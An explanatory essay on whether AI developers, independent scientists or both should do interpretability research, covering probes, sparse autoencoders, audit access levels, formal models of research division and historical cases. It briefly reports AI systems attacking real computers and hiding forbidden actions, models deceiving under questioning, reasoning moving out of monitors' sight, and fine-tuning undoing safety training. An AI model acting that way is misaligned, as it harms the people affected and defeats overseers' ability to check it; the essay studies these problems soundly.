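# Who should do AI interpretability research: developers, independent scientists, or both

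## What interpretability research involves and the three answers to who should do it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model and how that produces the model's behaviour. Today it focuses mostly on neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the leading systems, have staff who do this work. University groups, non-profits, a few specialised start-ups and scientists working alone also do it, on whatever models they can access. People disagree about who should explain the systems the public uses. Some would leave this to the company that trained the system, some would leave it to scientists with no stake in the system, and some want the two to split the work.

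### Why the makers of a model do not understand it

A programmer who wants an app to accept tips writes code that makes it do so, but nobody writes a language model's abilities in this way. The developer, meaning the company or laboratory that trains the model, designs a training procedure that runs through an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces, and don't need to in order to get a capable system. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Anthropic co-founder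 Chris Olah. He compares the developer to a gardener, who chooses the plant, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape that grows.

In one of Amodei's examples, someone asks a model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and it answers "Austin". The model might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas. Both would give the same answer, so to tell which happened, a researcher has to look at what the model computed between the question and the answer. The model turns the question into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are the same for every question. The resulting numbers are called activations, and they change with the input.

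Anyone who has a model's weights can print out every activation, but interpreting the activations is hard. A neuron, which is one position in a list of activations, usually responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A probe is the simplest way around this. The researcher collects activations from a few thousand sentences, half of them about places in Texas, and fits a small classifier to tell the halves apart. If *a* is the list of activations, the classifier computes *w·a + b* and labels the sentence "Texas" when the result is above zero. Fitting it means finding the *w* and *b* that make the fewest mistakes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple,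 really boring" and that they work. But a probe finds only the concept the researcher thought to look for, and its success shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no concept chosen beforehand. It is a second, much smaller network trained on the first one's activations. One half turns *a* into a far longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and the other half rebuilds an approximation *â* from *f*. In a common version, training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*·Σ|*fᵢ*|, the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each entry that is switched on. Researchers hope that each entry then stands for something a person can name, called a "feature". They read the texts that switch an entry on and give it a label, such as "Texas". Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects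 that even a small model may contain a billion or more. By following how features switch one another on, Anthropic's researchers found that the model answers the Dallas question through an intermediate step. The "Dallas" feature switches on "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" switches on "Austin".

Probes, sparse autoencoders and this kind of tracing belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the internal parts of a model that cause a behaviour. Its explanations are still incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Partly for such reasons, two of the largest developers no longer make complete explanation their main aim. Google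 DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### What each level of access lets a researcher ask

Everything described so far requires a model's activations, which outsiders cannot see for most commercial systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what examiners can do with different kinds of access. One of its examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, such as when a chatbot changes its answers after a user mentions being conservative or liberal.

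With black-box access, a researcher can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. The researcher can still ask the same question under both political labels and compare the replies. A difference in the suspected direction reveals the fault, but finding no difference shows little, because there are too many possible conversations to try. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is unreliable, since the justifications language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer, as Casper and colleagues note from earlier work. Reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works may also become less useful, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is, according to Lindsey, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating AI incidents, describes the typical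 investigator with only black-box access as an outside regulator who arrives after the incident.

Fine-tuning access lets a researcher train the model further on new examples, sometimes through a paid service and without seeing the weights. Researchers can use it to test whether unwanted behavior that developers have trained out of a model can return. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid safety training. A researcher could check in the same way whether a chatbot has lost its political sycophancy or whether light retraining brings it back.

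White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and activations. With it, a researcher can train a classifier, called a probe, to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no probe can tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any set of sample conversations. Researchers can do white-box work without possessing the weights if the developer lets them run whatever procedures they like on its servers. Casper and colleagues say outsiders would then lose only the ability to copy the model, but they call designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open problem. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their weights. A range of "grey-box" arrangements falls between black-box and white-box access. In these, the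 developer reveals some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

Weights alone rarely show where a behaviour came from. To find out, a researcher needs the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The researcher can then investigate at which stage the sycophancy appeared, and whether the people who rated the model's answers during training rewarded agreement. Casper and colleagues classify training data, code and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because even complete white-box access does not include them.

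Employee-level access lets outsiders examine the company as well as the model. They can find out whether anyone had noticed a problem, what the company tried and why it released the model anyway. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders who would observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. Such embedded assessors are new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive such access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

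How long researchers have with a model also matters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a separate dimension from access to the model and information about it. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who has full access to a model's internals for four days may learn less than one who can only chat with it for a year.

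### Four jobs under one name

Interpretability research includes inventing methods, applying them to a particular system, checking the resulting explanation, and acting on it. These tasks have different requirements, and people who argue over who should do the research sometimes have different tasks in mind.

Inventing an interpretability method seldom requires the newest model. The technique behind sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, and Amodei says that Anthropic and others discovered in parallel that it could untangle a network's concepts. He adds that much of this research doesn't need huge computing resources. But researchers who want to explain a particular model have to apply the method to that model, because explanations don't carry over from one model to another. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up things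 they were not allowed to do. To investigate such an incident, researchers need access to the internals of the system involved.

An explanation of a network is a hypothesis, so researchers need to test it. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a network into breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are right. For the Dallas question, a researcher could suppress the "Texas" feature and put "California" in its place. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to "Sacramento". In another intervention, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also test a method together with the people who use it through an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and see whether others find it.

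Acting on an explanation means retraining the model, adding a monitor, or delaying or cancelling a release. For a closed model, only the developer can do these things directly, though outsiders can publish their findings and governments can compel the developer to act. Retraining can also make later checks less reliable. In a footnote, Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. If a developer trains a model directly on what its interpretability tools show, the tools may stop detecting problems that remain. That is a reason to keep the people who repair a model somewhat separate from those who examine it, even if they all work for one company.

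Researchers' goals differ as well. When Conor Griffin interviewed Nanda and Been Kim, a colleague at Google DeepMind, Nanda said his original motive was the safety of future, far more powerful systems. Others want to prevent the harms of present systems, such as algorithmic bias, or study AI models out of scientific curiosity about intelligence. Nanda and Kim also both wanted to help ordinary users understand the systems they work with. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this through conversation, with the model adapting its explanations to what the user does not yet understand. A scientist who is curious about intelligence may be content with a small model from years ago. A person whose mortgage application failed needs a reason for one decision, and a safety team needs the newest model, preferably before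 anyone else can use it. Each would have a different task in mind when answering who should do interpretability research.

### The three answers

An outside researcher here means anyone who studies a system without working for its developer. An independent researcher is an outside researcher whom the developer does not pay and cannot stop from publishing.

The argument for developers is that they have access to the models and can repair what they find. Amodei's essay is the fullest statement of this argument from the head of a developer. He argues that many of AI's dangers come from opacity. A model that deceives people would also behave well under questioning, so behaviour alone cannot rule deception out. He wants to examine a model with something like a medical scan, treat it with further training, then scan it again to see whether the treatment worked. Whoever does this must be able to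 retrain the model. He also thinks the work must start soon, because AI's abilities are growing faster than people's understanding of it, and Anthropic set itself the goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. He adds that developers have a commercial motive, because customers in some industries will pay for systems that can explain their decisions. He calls the field a natural fit for academic and independent researchers too, so he is not arguing that developers should work alone. Some companies have gone further and resisted outside inspection. Casper and colleagues quote Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, as arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

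The case for relying on independent scientists starts from developers' interest in the results. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, observes that the people with the deepest access to these systems are often those with the strongest reason to show that they can be "understood, governed, and trusted". The essay opens with an Anthropic research post about emotion concepts in Claude, which has a button at the top inviting readers to try the product. Moller does not accuse anyone of faking results, but sees bias in the choice of questions and the emphasis given to findings. A company shows that models can hide dangerous behaviour, then that probes can detect it. Each result may be sound, but the public also learns from the sequence whom to trust. Start-ups that sell interpretability tools have a similar interest, so working outside an AI developer is not enough to make a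 researcher disinterested. Moller does not reject corporate research, and asks readers to separate what a result demonstrates from the authority it lends to the company that published it. Moller also describes a difficulty for this position, which is that researchers without access to a model's internals have to give up the questions that require it.

Many people want both developers and outsiders to do the research, but they divide the work differently. Amodei wants companies, universities and non-profits all to work on the science, with outsiders taking up the many parts that don't need large amounts of computing power. Casper and colleagues want outside auditors to have white-box and outside-the-box access to systems, and expect developers to benefit from the more precise diagnoses. Under Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, embedded outsiders verify whether the company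 keeps its safety commitments and look for what it has missed, while Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. In announcing the agreement, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such outsiders should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

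## Formal models of how research should be divided

Each of the three answers rests on beliefs about how research works, such as that people close to a system learn more about it, or that a field does better when its members disagree. Philosophers of science and economists have turned such beliefs into simple mathematical models, in which they calculate how often imaginary scientists succeed depending on what they choose to study. Nobody built the models below with AI in mind, and they are too simple to settle who should do interpretability research, but they show what would have to be true for one arrangement to work better than another.

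### Spreading scientists over rival methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give each of them the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't solved the problem. A choice that is reasonable for each chemist can be bad for the community, which would want someone to try the worse method in case the better one fails.

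The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose six scientists choose between method A, which succeeds with probability *p*ₐ = 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) when *n* people work on it, and method B, which succeeds with probability *p*ᵦ = 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). With equal numbers of people, A is twice as likely to succeed as B, but the first person on A adds 0.4 to its probability of success and the sixth adds only 0.0125. If the methods succeed independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *p*ᵦ).

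| Workers on A | Workers on B | Chance A works | Chance B works | Chance at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.7875 | 0 | 0.7875 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.805 |

Moving one person from A to B lowers A's chance of success by 0.0125 but adds a 0.045 chance that B succeeds where A fails, which is the chance that A fails (0.225) times the chance that B works (0.2). Moving a second person raises the overall chance of success slightly more, and moving a third lowers it. Kitcher's own version simplifies the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. In that version, dividing the group helps when the workforce is large, when extra people quickly improve a method's chances, or when the two methods are similarly promising.

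Scientists who each pick the better method will all choose A. Kitcher asks what happens if they instead want a prize, which everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning. With all six on A, each has a 0.7875 ÷ 6, or about 0.13, chance of the prize. Someone who switched to B alone would have a 0.2 chance, so one person switches. A second person would have a 0.15 chance on B against 0.155 on A, so no one else does. The group settles at five on A and one on B, with a 0.82 chance of success, without anyone aiming to help the community. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why science rewards whoever is first to a discovery at the expense of everyone else, however close they were. He treats the rule as a way to spread effort over research programmes so that society benefits most.

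The result in this example is fragile because the prize-seekers' calculation ignores the possibility that both methods work and the larger group finishes first. If each group is equally likely to win such a race, the lone switcher's chance of winning the prize falls from 0.2 to about 0.12, which is less than the 0.13 from staying on A, so all six stay. Rewarding whoever is first also does little for people who check others' findings, and *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that this rule systematically discourages replication. This is a real drawback in interpretability, where someone other than the discoverer ought to test each explanation.

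Kitcher and Strevens both describe races to a single answer. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) think most science is different, because one group's discovery usually leads to further work on the topic. They simulate scientists moving across a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. "Followers", who lean towards what others have already found, do worse than scientists who ignore one another. "Mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have taken, do far better than either, and they make followers more productive in mixed populations.

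Interpretability includes both kinds of problem. Kitcher's calculations apply fairly well to finding out why one AI model attacked a computer system, because that problem has an end point. The landscape model is better suited to inventing methods, which has no end point. If outside researchers follow Google DeepMind and Anthropic and no longer pursue complete explanations, the field loses its mavericks on that question, even if each researcher has good reasons for leaving it.

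Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. Nobody gains by switching to such a method alone, so the whole group can get stuck on its current methods. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. Developers with interpretability teams have such directors, whereas a lone academic may never gather a critical mass.

### Which stages suit universities and which suit firms

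In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) distinguish firms from universities by firms' power to direct scientists. The usual economic case for public research is that firms underinvest in ideas they can't keep to themselves. Aghion and colleagues set this aside by assuming that anyone can own an idea at any stage, and find that universities are still worth having.

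In their model, scientists refine an idea through a series of stages, and only a finished product pays. At each stage a scientist sees the idea and then prefers either the practical line of work, which might advance it, or some other line. A university pays a basic wage *R* and lets the scientist choose, so the practical work gets done with probability *a*. A firm insists on it. Scientists who have to do the work they like less suffer a cost *z*, and since this happens with probability 1 − *a*, the firm must offer a wage of *R* + (1 − *a*)*z*. If practical work succeeds with probability *p* and reaching the next stage is worth *V*, the expected payoffs are:

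- firm: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *a*)*z*
- university: *apV* − *R*

The firm does better when (1 − *a*)*pV* is greater than (1 − *a*)*z*, which is to say when *pV* is greater than *z*. The value of *a* drops out. Scientists who would often choose the practical line anyway gain less from direction, but they also charge less for accepting it, in the same proportion. With *p* = 0.5 and *z* = 3, a stage should move to a firm once *V* passes 6. (If 3 were the whole wage gap and *a* were 0.4, *z* would be 5 and the switch would come at *V* = 10.)

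If *z* stays at 3 and *a* at 0.4, the basic wage is 0.2, and a product worth 20 needs three successful stages, then the firm's wage is 2. The last stage is worth 8 in a firm (half of 20, less the wage) and 3.8 in a university. Success at the middle stage leads to a stage worth 8, so the middle stage is worth 2 in a firm and 1.4 in a university. At the first stage, a firm would lose 1 and a university would gain 0.2. A university should therefore do the first stage and a firm the other two. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best for a firm to do the earlier stages and a university the later ones, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage.

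They then allow for the possibility that a scientist who strays from the original line of research discovers a new one. The new line may be valuable but too far from a product for any firm to develop at the wages it pays. Handing the original idea to a firm now has a second disadvantage, because these new lines never get developed. If a scientist who strayed had a one in ten chance of opening up lines worth 20, the switch in the earlier example would move from *V* = 6 to *V* = 10.

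Parts of this model fit interpretability well. Developing new methods is early-stage work, and building a monitor that runs on a product is late-stage work. The model also allows for firms that give scientists some freedom, as 3M and Google did by letting certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. It predicts that managers will exercise more authority as a project nears completion. The two developers' shift towards problems that could yield useful results sooner looks like an example, though disappointing results could explain it just as well.

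The wage argument fits interpretability less well. Aghion and colleagues support the claim that scientists give up salary for freedom by citing Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which implied a gap of roughly 20–30% of salary. A biologist at a university can usually still study the cell of their choice, but an interpretability researcher who wants to study the newest closed model may be unable to do so there, even with every other freedom. For such a person *z* could be small, or even negative, and the developer could hire them cheaply for very basic work. This may partly explain why developers have done so much early-stage interpretability, which the model would otherwise assign to universities.

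The model also assumes that *V*, the value of success, is the same for the firm as for society. But an explanation that reveals a dangerous flaw in an AI model may be very valuable to the public and, at least in the short run, have negative value for the company about to release that model. In that case, a manager's power to direct scientists is no advantage, because the manager may direct them to other work.

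### How quickly results should spread

If developers and outsiders both do the research, they have to decide how much to tell each other. Zollman (2007) found that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, but it takes longer to reach a conclusion.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, illustrate the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.501, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they think is better, and sees the results of the doctors they are connected to. After seeing *s* successes and *f* failures with the new drug, a doctor multiplies the odds that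 it is better by (0.501/0.499)^(*s* − *f*). Each doctor then treats another 1,000 patients. Doctors learn nothing from the old drug's results, because its success rate is already known. So if they all stop using the new drug, they never discover that it is better.

The drugs are so similar that in about 46 of every 100 batches the new drug, though better, works for fewer than half the patients. When every doctor sees every result, a few such batches can lead the whole community to abandon it at once. If the doctors instead form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some will probably not see the bad batches and will keep prescribing the new drug. Their later results can persuade the others to return to it.

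Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference in quality between the alternatives. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage is under 2 percentage points if the new drug works with probability 0.51, and it disappears by 0.525, where only about 5 batches in 100 are misleading. Larger groups also benefit little. With 100 doctors and the original probability of 0.501, the fully connected community reaches the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average and the connected community 20.

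Even there, the authors prefer other remedies. Some researchers can keep investigating the unpopular option, or the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either would prevent a premature verdict without requiring anyone to ignore good evidence. A period of disagreement is still necessary in every version of the model they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many of the things that help teams solve problems work by keeping their candidate solutions varied for a while.

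Interpretability may well be one of the difficult cases, because few people can study any one closed model from the inside and it is often hard to tell whether one method explains a network better than another. Zollman's result is a better argument for having two teams examine the same model separately before they compare notes than for keeping models closed. Every doctor in Zollman's ring can prescribe the new drug, and results eventually reach everyone. Closing a model's weights shrinks the community that can run the experiment, and small communities go wrong most often.

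### How a funder can tilt a field without corrupting anyone

In Zollman's model, everyone measures success the same way. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) drops this assumption, drawing on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so in the 1970s many cardiologists hoped that suppressing it would prevent them. Some researchers tested the drugs by counting irregular beats, which took days or weeks. A more cautious group around Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded the researchers who counted beats. When one of them, Robert Winkle, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death.

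Holman and Bruner grant that every scientist involved may have been honest. Joel Morganroth, the leading beat-counter, had favoured the method before any company paid for his work. Funding let researchers like him publish more, so they wrote the textbooks and sat on the advisory panels. Their method then became standard, even among researchers without industry funding.

To rule out unconscious bias as the explanation, Holman and Bruner simulate 20 researchers whose beliefs and choices funding cannot affect. Patients do well with probability 0.5 untreated and 0.45 on the drug, but each researcher's method of measurement makes these figures look somewhat higher or lower. In one set of runs, a drug company pays for extra trials in each round by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than 0.03. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from an existing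 member, most likely a productive one. Even modest funding makes the community noticeably less likely to conclude that patients are better off without the drug, and more funding makes it less likely still. If all the researchers start with the same method, the company cannot select among them and the effect disappears.

Adding independent funding can make things worse. If a public agency supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, a researcher who could run 60 alone and runs another 20 with company money qualifies for public money too. In the simulation, the agency does much better if it excludes company-funded trials from the count.

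The conditions for this kind of selection exist in interpretability. Researchers disagree about what counts as a good explanation, and some tests are quicker and easier to pass than others. Measuring how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations resembles counting heartbeats. Testing whether people could use the resulting explanation to anticipate dangerous behavior is closer to checking whether the patient survives. A developer can also grant access to its models, which is scarcer than money and lets researchers publish work that nobody else can attempt. This strengthens Moller's concern about which questions get asked, since such selection can occur even when the researchers answering them are honest.

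The simulation cannot show that developers select in this way. Its drug company gains whenever the drug looks good, whereas a developer that relies on a faulty monitor may be harmed by it, and so has some reason to support demanding tests. Measured effects of sponsorship in other fields are better evidence of whether developers select this way. But the finding about public money applies directly to interpretability. A grant committee that ranks interpretability researchers by output should ask how much of that output depended on a developer's permission.

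### What changes when the weights are closed

Kitcher, Zollman, and Holman and Bruner let every scientist try every method. A closed AI model breaks this assumption, and how much that lowers the group's chance of success depends on how many of the scientists work for the developer. Suppose method A in the first example requires the model's weights. If four of the six scientists work for the developer, they can use A while the other two use B, and the group reaches the best possible chance of 0.825. If only two work for the developer, the best available split is two on A and four on B, and the chance drops to 0.75. That is worse than if all six had access and made no attempt to divide the work. If all six work for a developer that tells everyone to use A, the chance is 0.7875.

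In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm can buy an idea and exclude others from it, but the idea begins in a university and moves to a firm later. A closed AI model belongs to a firm from the start, which resembles the case they call early privatisation. They would expect the loss to fall on offshoots, meaning basic questions raised by the AI model that its owner has no commercial reason to pursue and nobody else can pursue. They assume that firms cannot sell such questions back to universities for anything near their full value. An agreement that gives outsiders access to an AI model is, in effect, an attempt to get round this obstacle.

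A closer parallel to opening a model's weights comes from genetics, where researchers depend on specially bred mice. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues use the university-and-firm model to predict how genetics research changes when key inputs like these become more open. They expect private researchers to concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents, and academics to pursue longer projects. If AI researchers behave the same way, wider access to closed models would mostly add to basic research, and the developers' own staff would still do much of the rest.

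## Who explained machines and medicines that others had built

People have often used machines and medicines for years before anyone could explain how they worked. Unlike the imaginary scientists in the formal models, the people in the six cases below had employers, budgets and limited access to what they were studying.

| Case | Who built it | Who explained it | What the explainer could examine | Who paid | How long it took |
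|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | British engineers, from 1712 | Sadi Carnot, a French officer on leave | Published measurements, factories he visited | No known sponsor | 112 years to a theory, 26 more to correct it |
| Air-cooled aircraft engines | US manufacturers | The NACA, a federal laboratory | Borrowed aircraft in its own wind tunnels | Congress | About 2 years to a working engine cover, 10 to an explanation |
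| Aspirin | Bayer | John Vane, Royal College of Surgeons | The drug, which anyone could buy | The college employed him | 72 years |
| Transistor | Bell Labs | Bell Labs | Everything | AT&T, the telephone company | Partly in advance, the rest within about 2 years |
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Volkswagen | West Virginia University, then US regulators | Two Volkswagens on the road, later the company's answers | A non-profit, then governments | Nearly 5 years on sale before the tests |
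| Crash of USAir Flight 427 | Boeing | The NTSB, with Boeing and others assisting | Wreckage, flight recorders, Boeing's records and engineers | Congress; companies paid their own staff | 4½ years |

### Explanations that arrived decades late

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and engineers improved such engines for more than a century without a general theory of how the machines turned heat into work. Sadi Carnot published one in 1824. He was on permanent leave from the French army, and the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (2008) finds no record that he was formally connected with any firm. He attended courses in Paris, visited factories and took his data from other people's publications.

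Carnot wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat, and whether some other substance would do better than steam. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive Carnot's engine in reverse and return all the heat to the boiler, with some work left over. The pair could then run forever without fuel. Carnot took this to be impossible, and concluded that no engine can do better than the reversible one and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

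In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction (*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*T*₁ of its heat into work, where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. A boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C give at most 16%. If higher pressure raises the boiler to 140°C, the limit rises to 24%.

This theory did little to help engineers build better engines, because most of them already knew Carnot's practical advice, such as letting the steam expand over a large range of temperature. Hardly anyone cited the book for ten years. Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, ‘Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics’*, guesses that physicists ignored it because they saw Carnot as an engineer. That can't be the whole reason, because the French Academy of Sciences heard a very favourable review within weeks. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography adds that the book offered engineers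 little they could use and relied on a theory of heat that was losing support. Carnot had treated heat as a fluid that nothing can destroy. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius showed that Carnot's theorem was right but its proof needed changing, because an engine uses up some of its heat.

Meanwhile, engineers had made progress by sharing measurements. Mine owners in Cornwall had to bring coal from Wales by sea, so fuel was expensive. From 1811 they paid for a monthly report on the county's pumping engines, which Nuvolari describes in *Data for engineering design*. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, compiled each engine's design, operating procedures and fuel efficiency. Engineers could see which designs did best and make small changes to them, and efficiency rose rapidly until the 1840s. They also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% before 1813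 to 0.89% over the next four decades, while its engineers were developing the best pumping engines.

Some engineers outside Cornwall refused to believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that the Cornish results must be exaggerated because they exceeded the natural limits of steam. He relied on the same mistaken theory of heat as Carnot. The public records were good, but the available theory could not account for them, and people who trusted the theory too much dismissed the records.

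People also used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Chemists at the German company Bayer made a pure, stable form of acetylsalicylic acid in 1897, and the company registered the name Aspirin in March 1899, according to *The 125th Anniversary of Aspirin*. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* credits the French chemist Charles Gerhardt with making an earlier form of the compound in 1853.

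It is uncertain who developed aspirin at Bayer. In the usual account, the chemist Felix Hoffmann did so because he wanted a gentler medicine for his father's rheumatism. This account first appeared in 1934, in a footnote by a retired chemist from Bayer's parent company. In *The discovery of aspirin*, Sneader (2000) instead credits Hoffmann's Jewish superior, Arthur Eichengrün, and argues that the story changed after the Nazis came to power. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Bayer disputes this.

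In 1971, John Vane, working at the Royal College of Surgeons in London, explained aspirin's main effects by showing that it suppresses the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. In one of his techniques, described in *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology* (Aronson, 2020), he passed an animal's blood over strips of tissue, such as rat stomach and rabbit artery, before returning it to the animal. The strips tightened or relaxed in response to substances in the blood. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts that in the mid-1970s Majerus and colleagues used radioactively labelled aspirin and purified proteins to find out how aspirin suppresses prostaglandin production. Aspirin attaches part of its molecule to an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins.

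Vane needed nothing from Bayer, since any pharmacy sold aspirin. But limited access doesn't explain the 72-year wait, because Bayer had the drug and its own chemists throughout. Much of the necessary knowledge about prostaglandins dates only from the 1960s. Vane also didn't think that such work belonged only in universities. In 1973 he moved to the Wellcome Foundation, a drug company, despite the doubts of friends who believed that good science happened only in academia. Vane wrote in *John R. Vane*, an autobiographical account for the Nobel Foundation, that "those friends were wrong."

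### A public laboratory for private manufacturers

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which Congress created in 1915, was a more deliberate arrangement. It studied problems of flight at public expense and passed the results to aircraft manufacturers. Alex Roland's *Model Research* (online from NASA, 2024) and James Hansen's *Engineer in Charge* (online from NASA, 2023), both official histories, describe its rules. Manufacturers had no representatives on the main committee. Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, had argued in 1915 that the government should keep control because private members would have commercial interests. Companies could join technical subcommittees and, from 1926, suggest research at an annual conference. The NACA gave them its reports free and generally shared its findings with all of them at the same time. A company could also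 book idle equipment for private tests, at double the cost.

The NACA's best-known result began with a question at the first conference. The cylinders of air-cooled engines then stuck out into the wind, which cooled them but slowed the aircraft. Someone asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated. Fred Weick's team at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia tested ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one. They adjusted each until the engine stayed cool enough, then measured the drag. To their surprise, complete enclosure cut drag by a factor of almost three. In flight tests, it raised the speed of a borrowed army aeroplane from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The NACA published the design in November 1928 and won the main American aviation prize for it.

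*Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, by Hansen, describes how Weick's team found a good shape for the cowling by varying one thing at a time, without knowing why it worked. Journalists treated the cowling as a scientific invention that could improve any aeroplane, but cruder cowlings already existed and each aircraft needed its own fitting. When the team covered the wing engines of a three-engined Fokker, the aircraft's performance did not improve. They solved that problem by trying 21 engine positions, but by 1933 their measurements contradicted one another and the programme had stalled.

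Theodore Theodorsen, who led a small physics group at Langley, then built a dummy engine with one heated cylinder and measured the air pressure inside and outside the cowling. By the later 1930s his group had explained the cooling. The earlier designs had worked by forcing far more air through the engine than it needed, which wasted power. Engineers at the aircraft maker Vought had already reached the same conclusion independently. Trial and error had produced a useful product in about two years, but the explanation came about ten years after the original question. Interpretability researchers who have a monitor that works on one AI model may be in Weick's position, with little idea whether it will work on the next.

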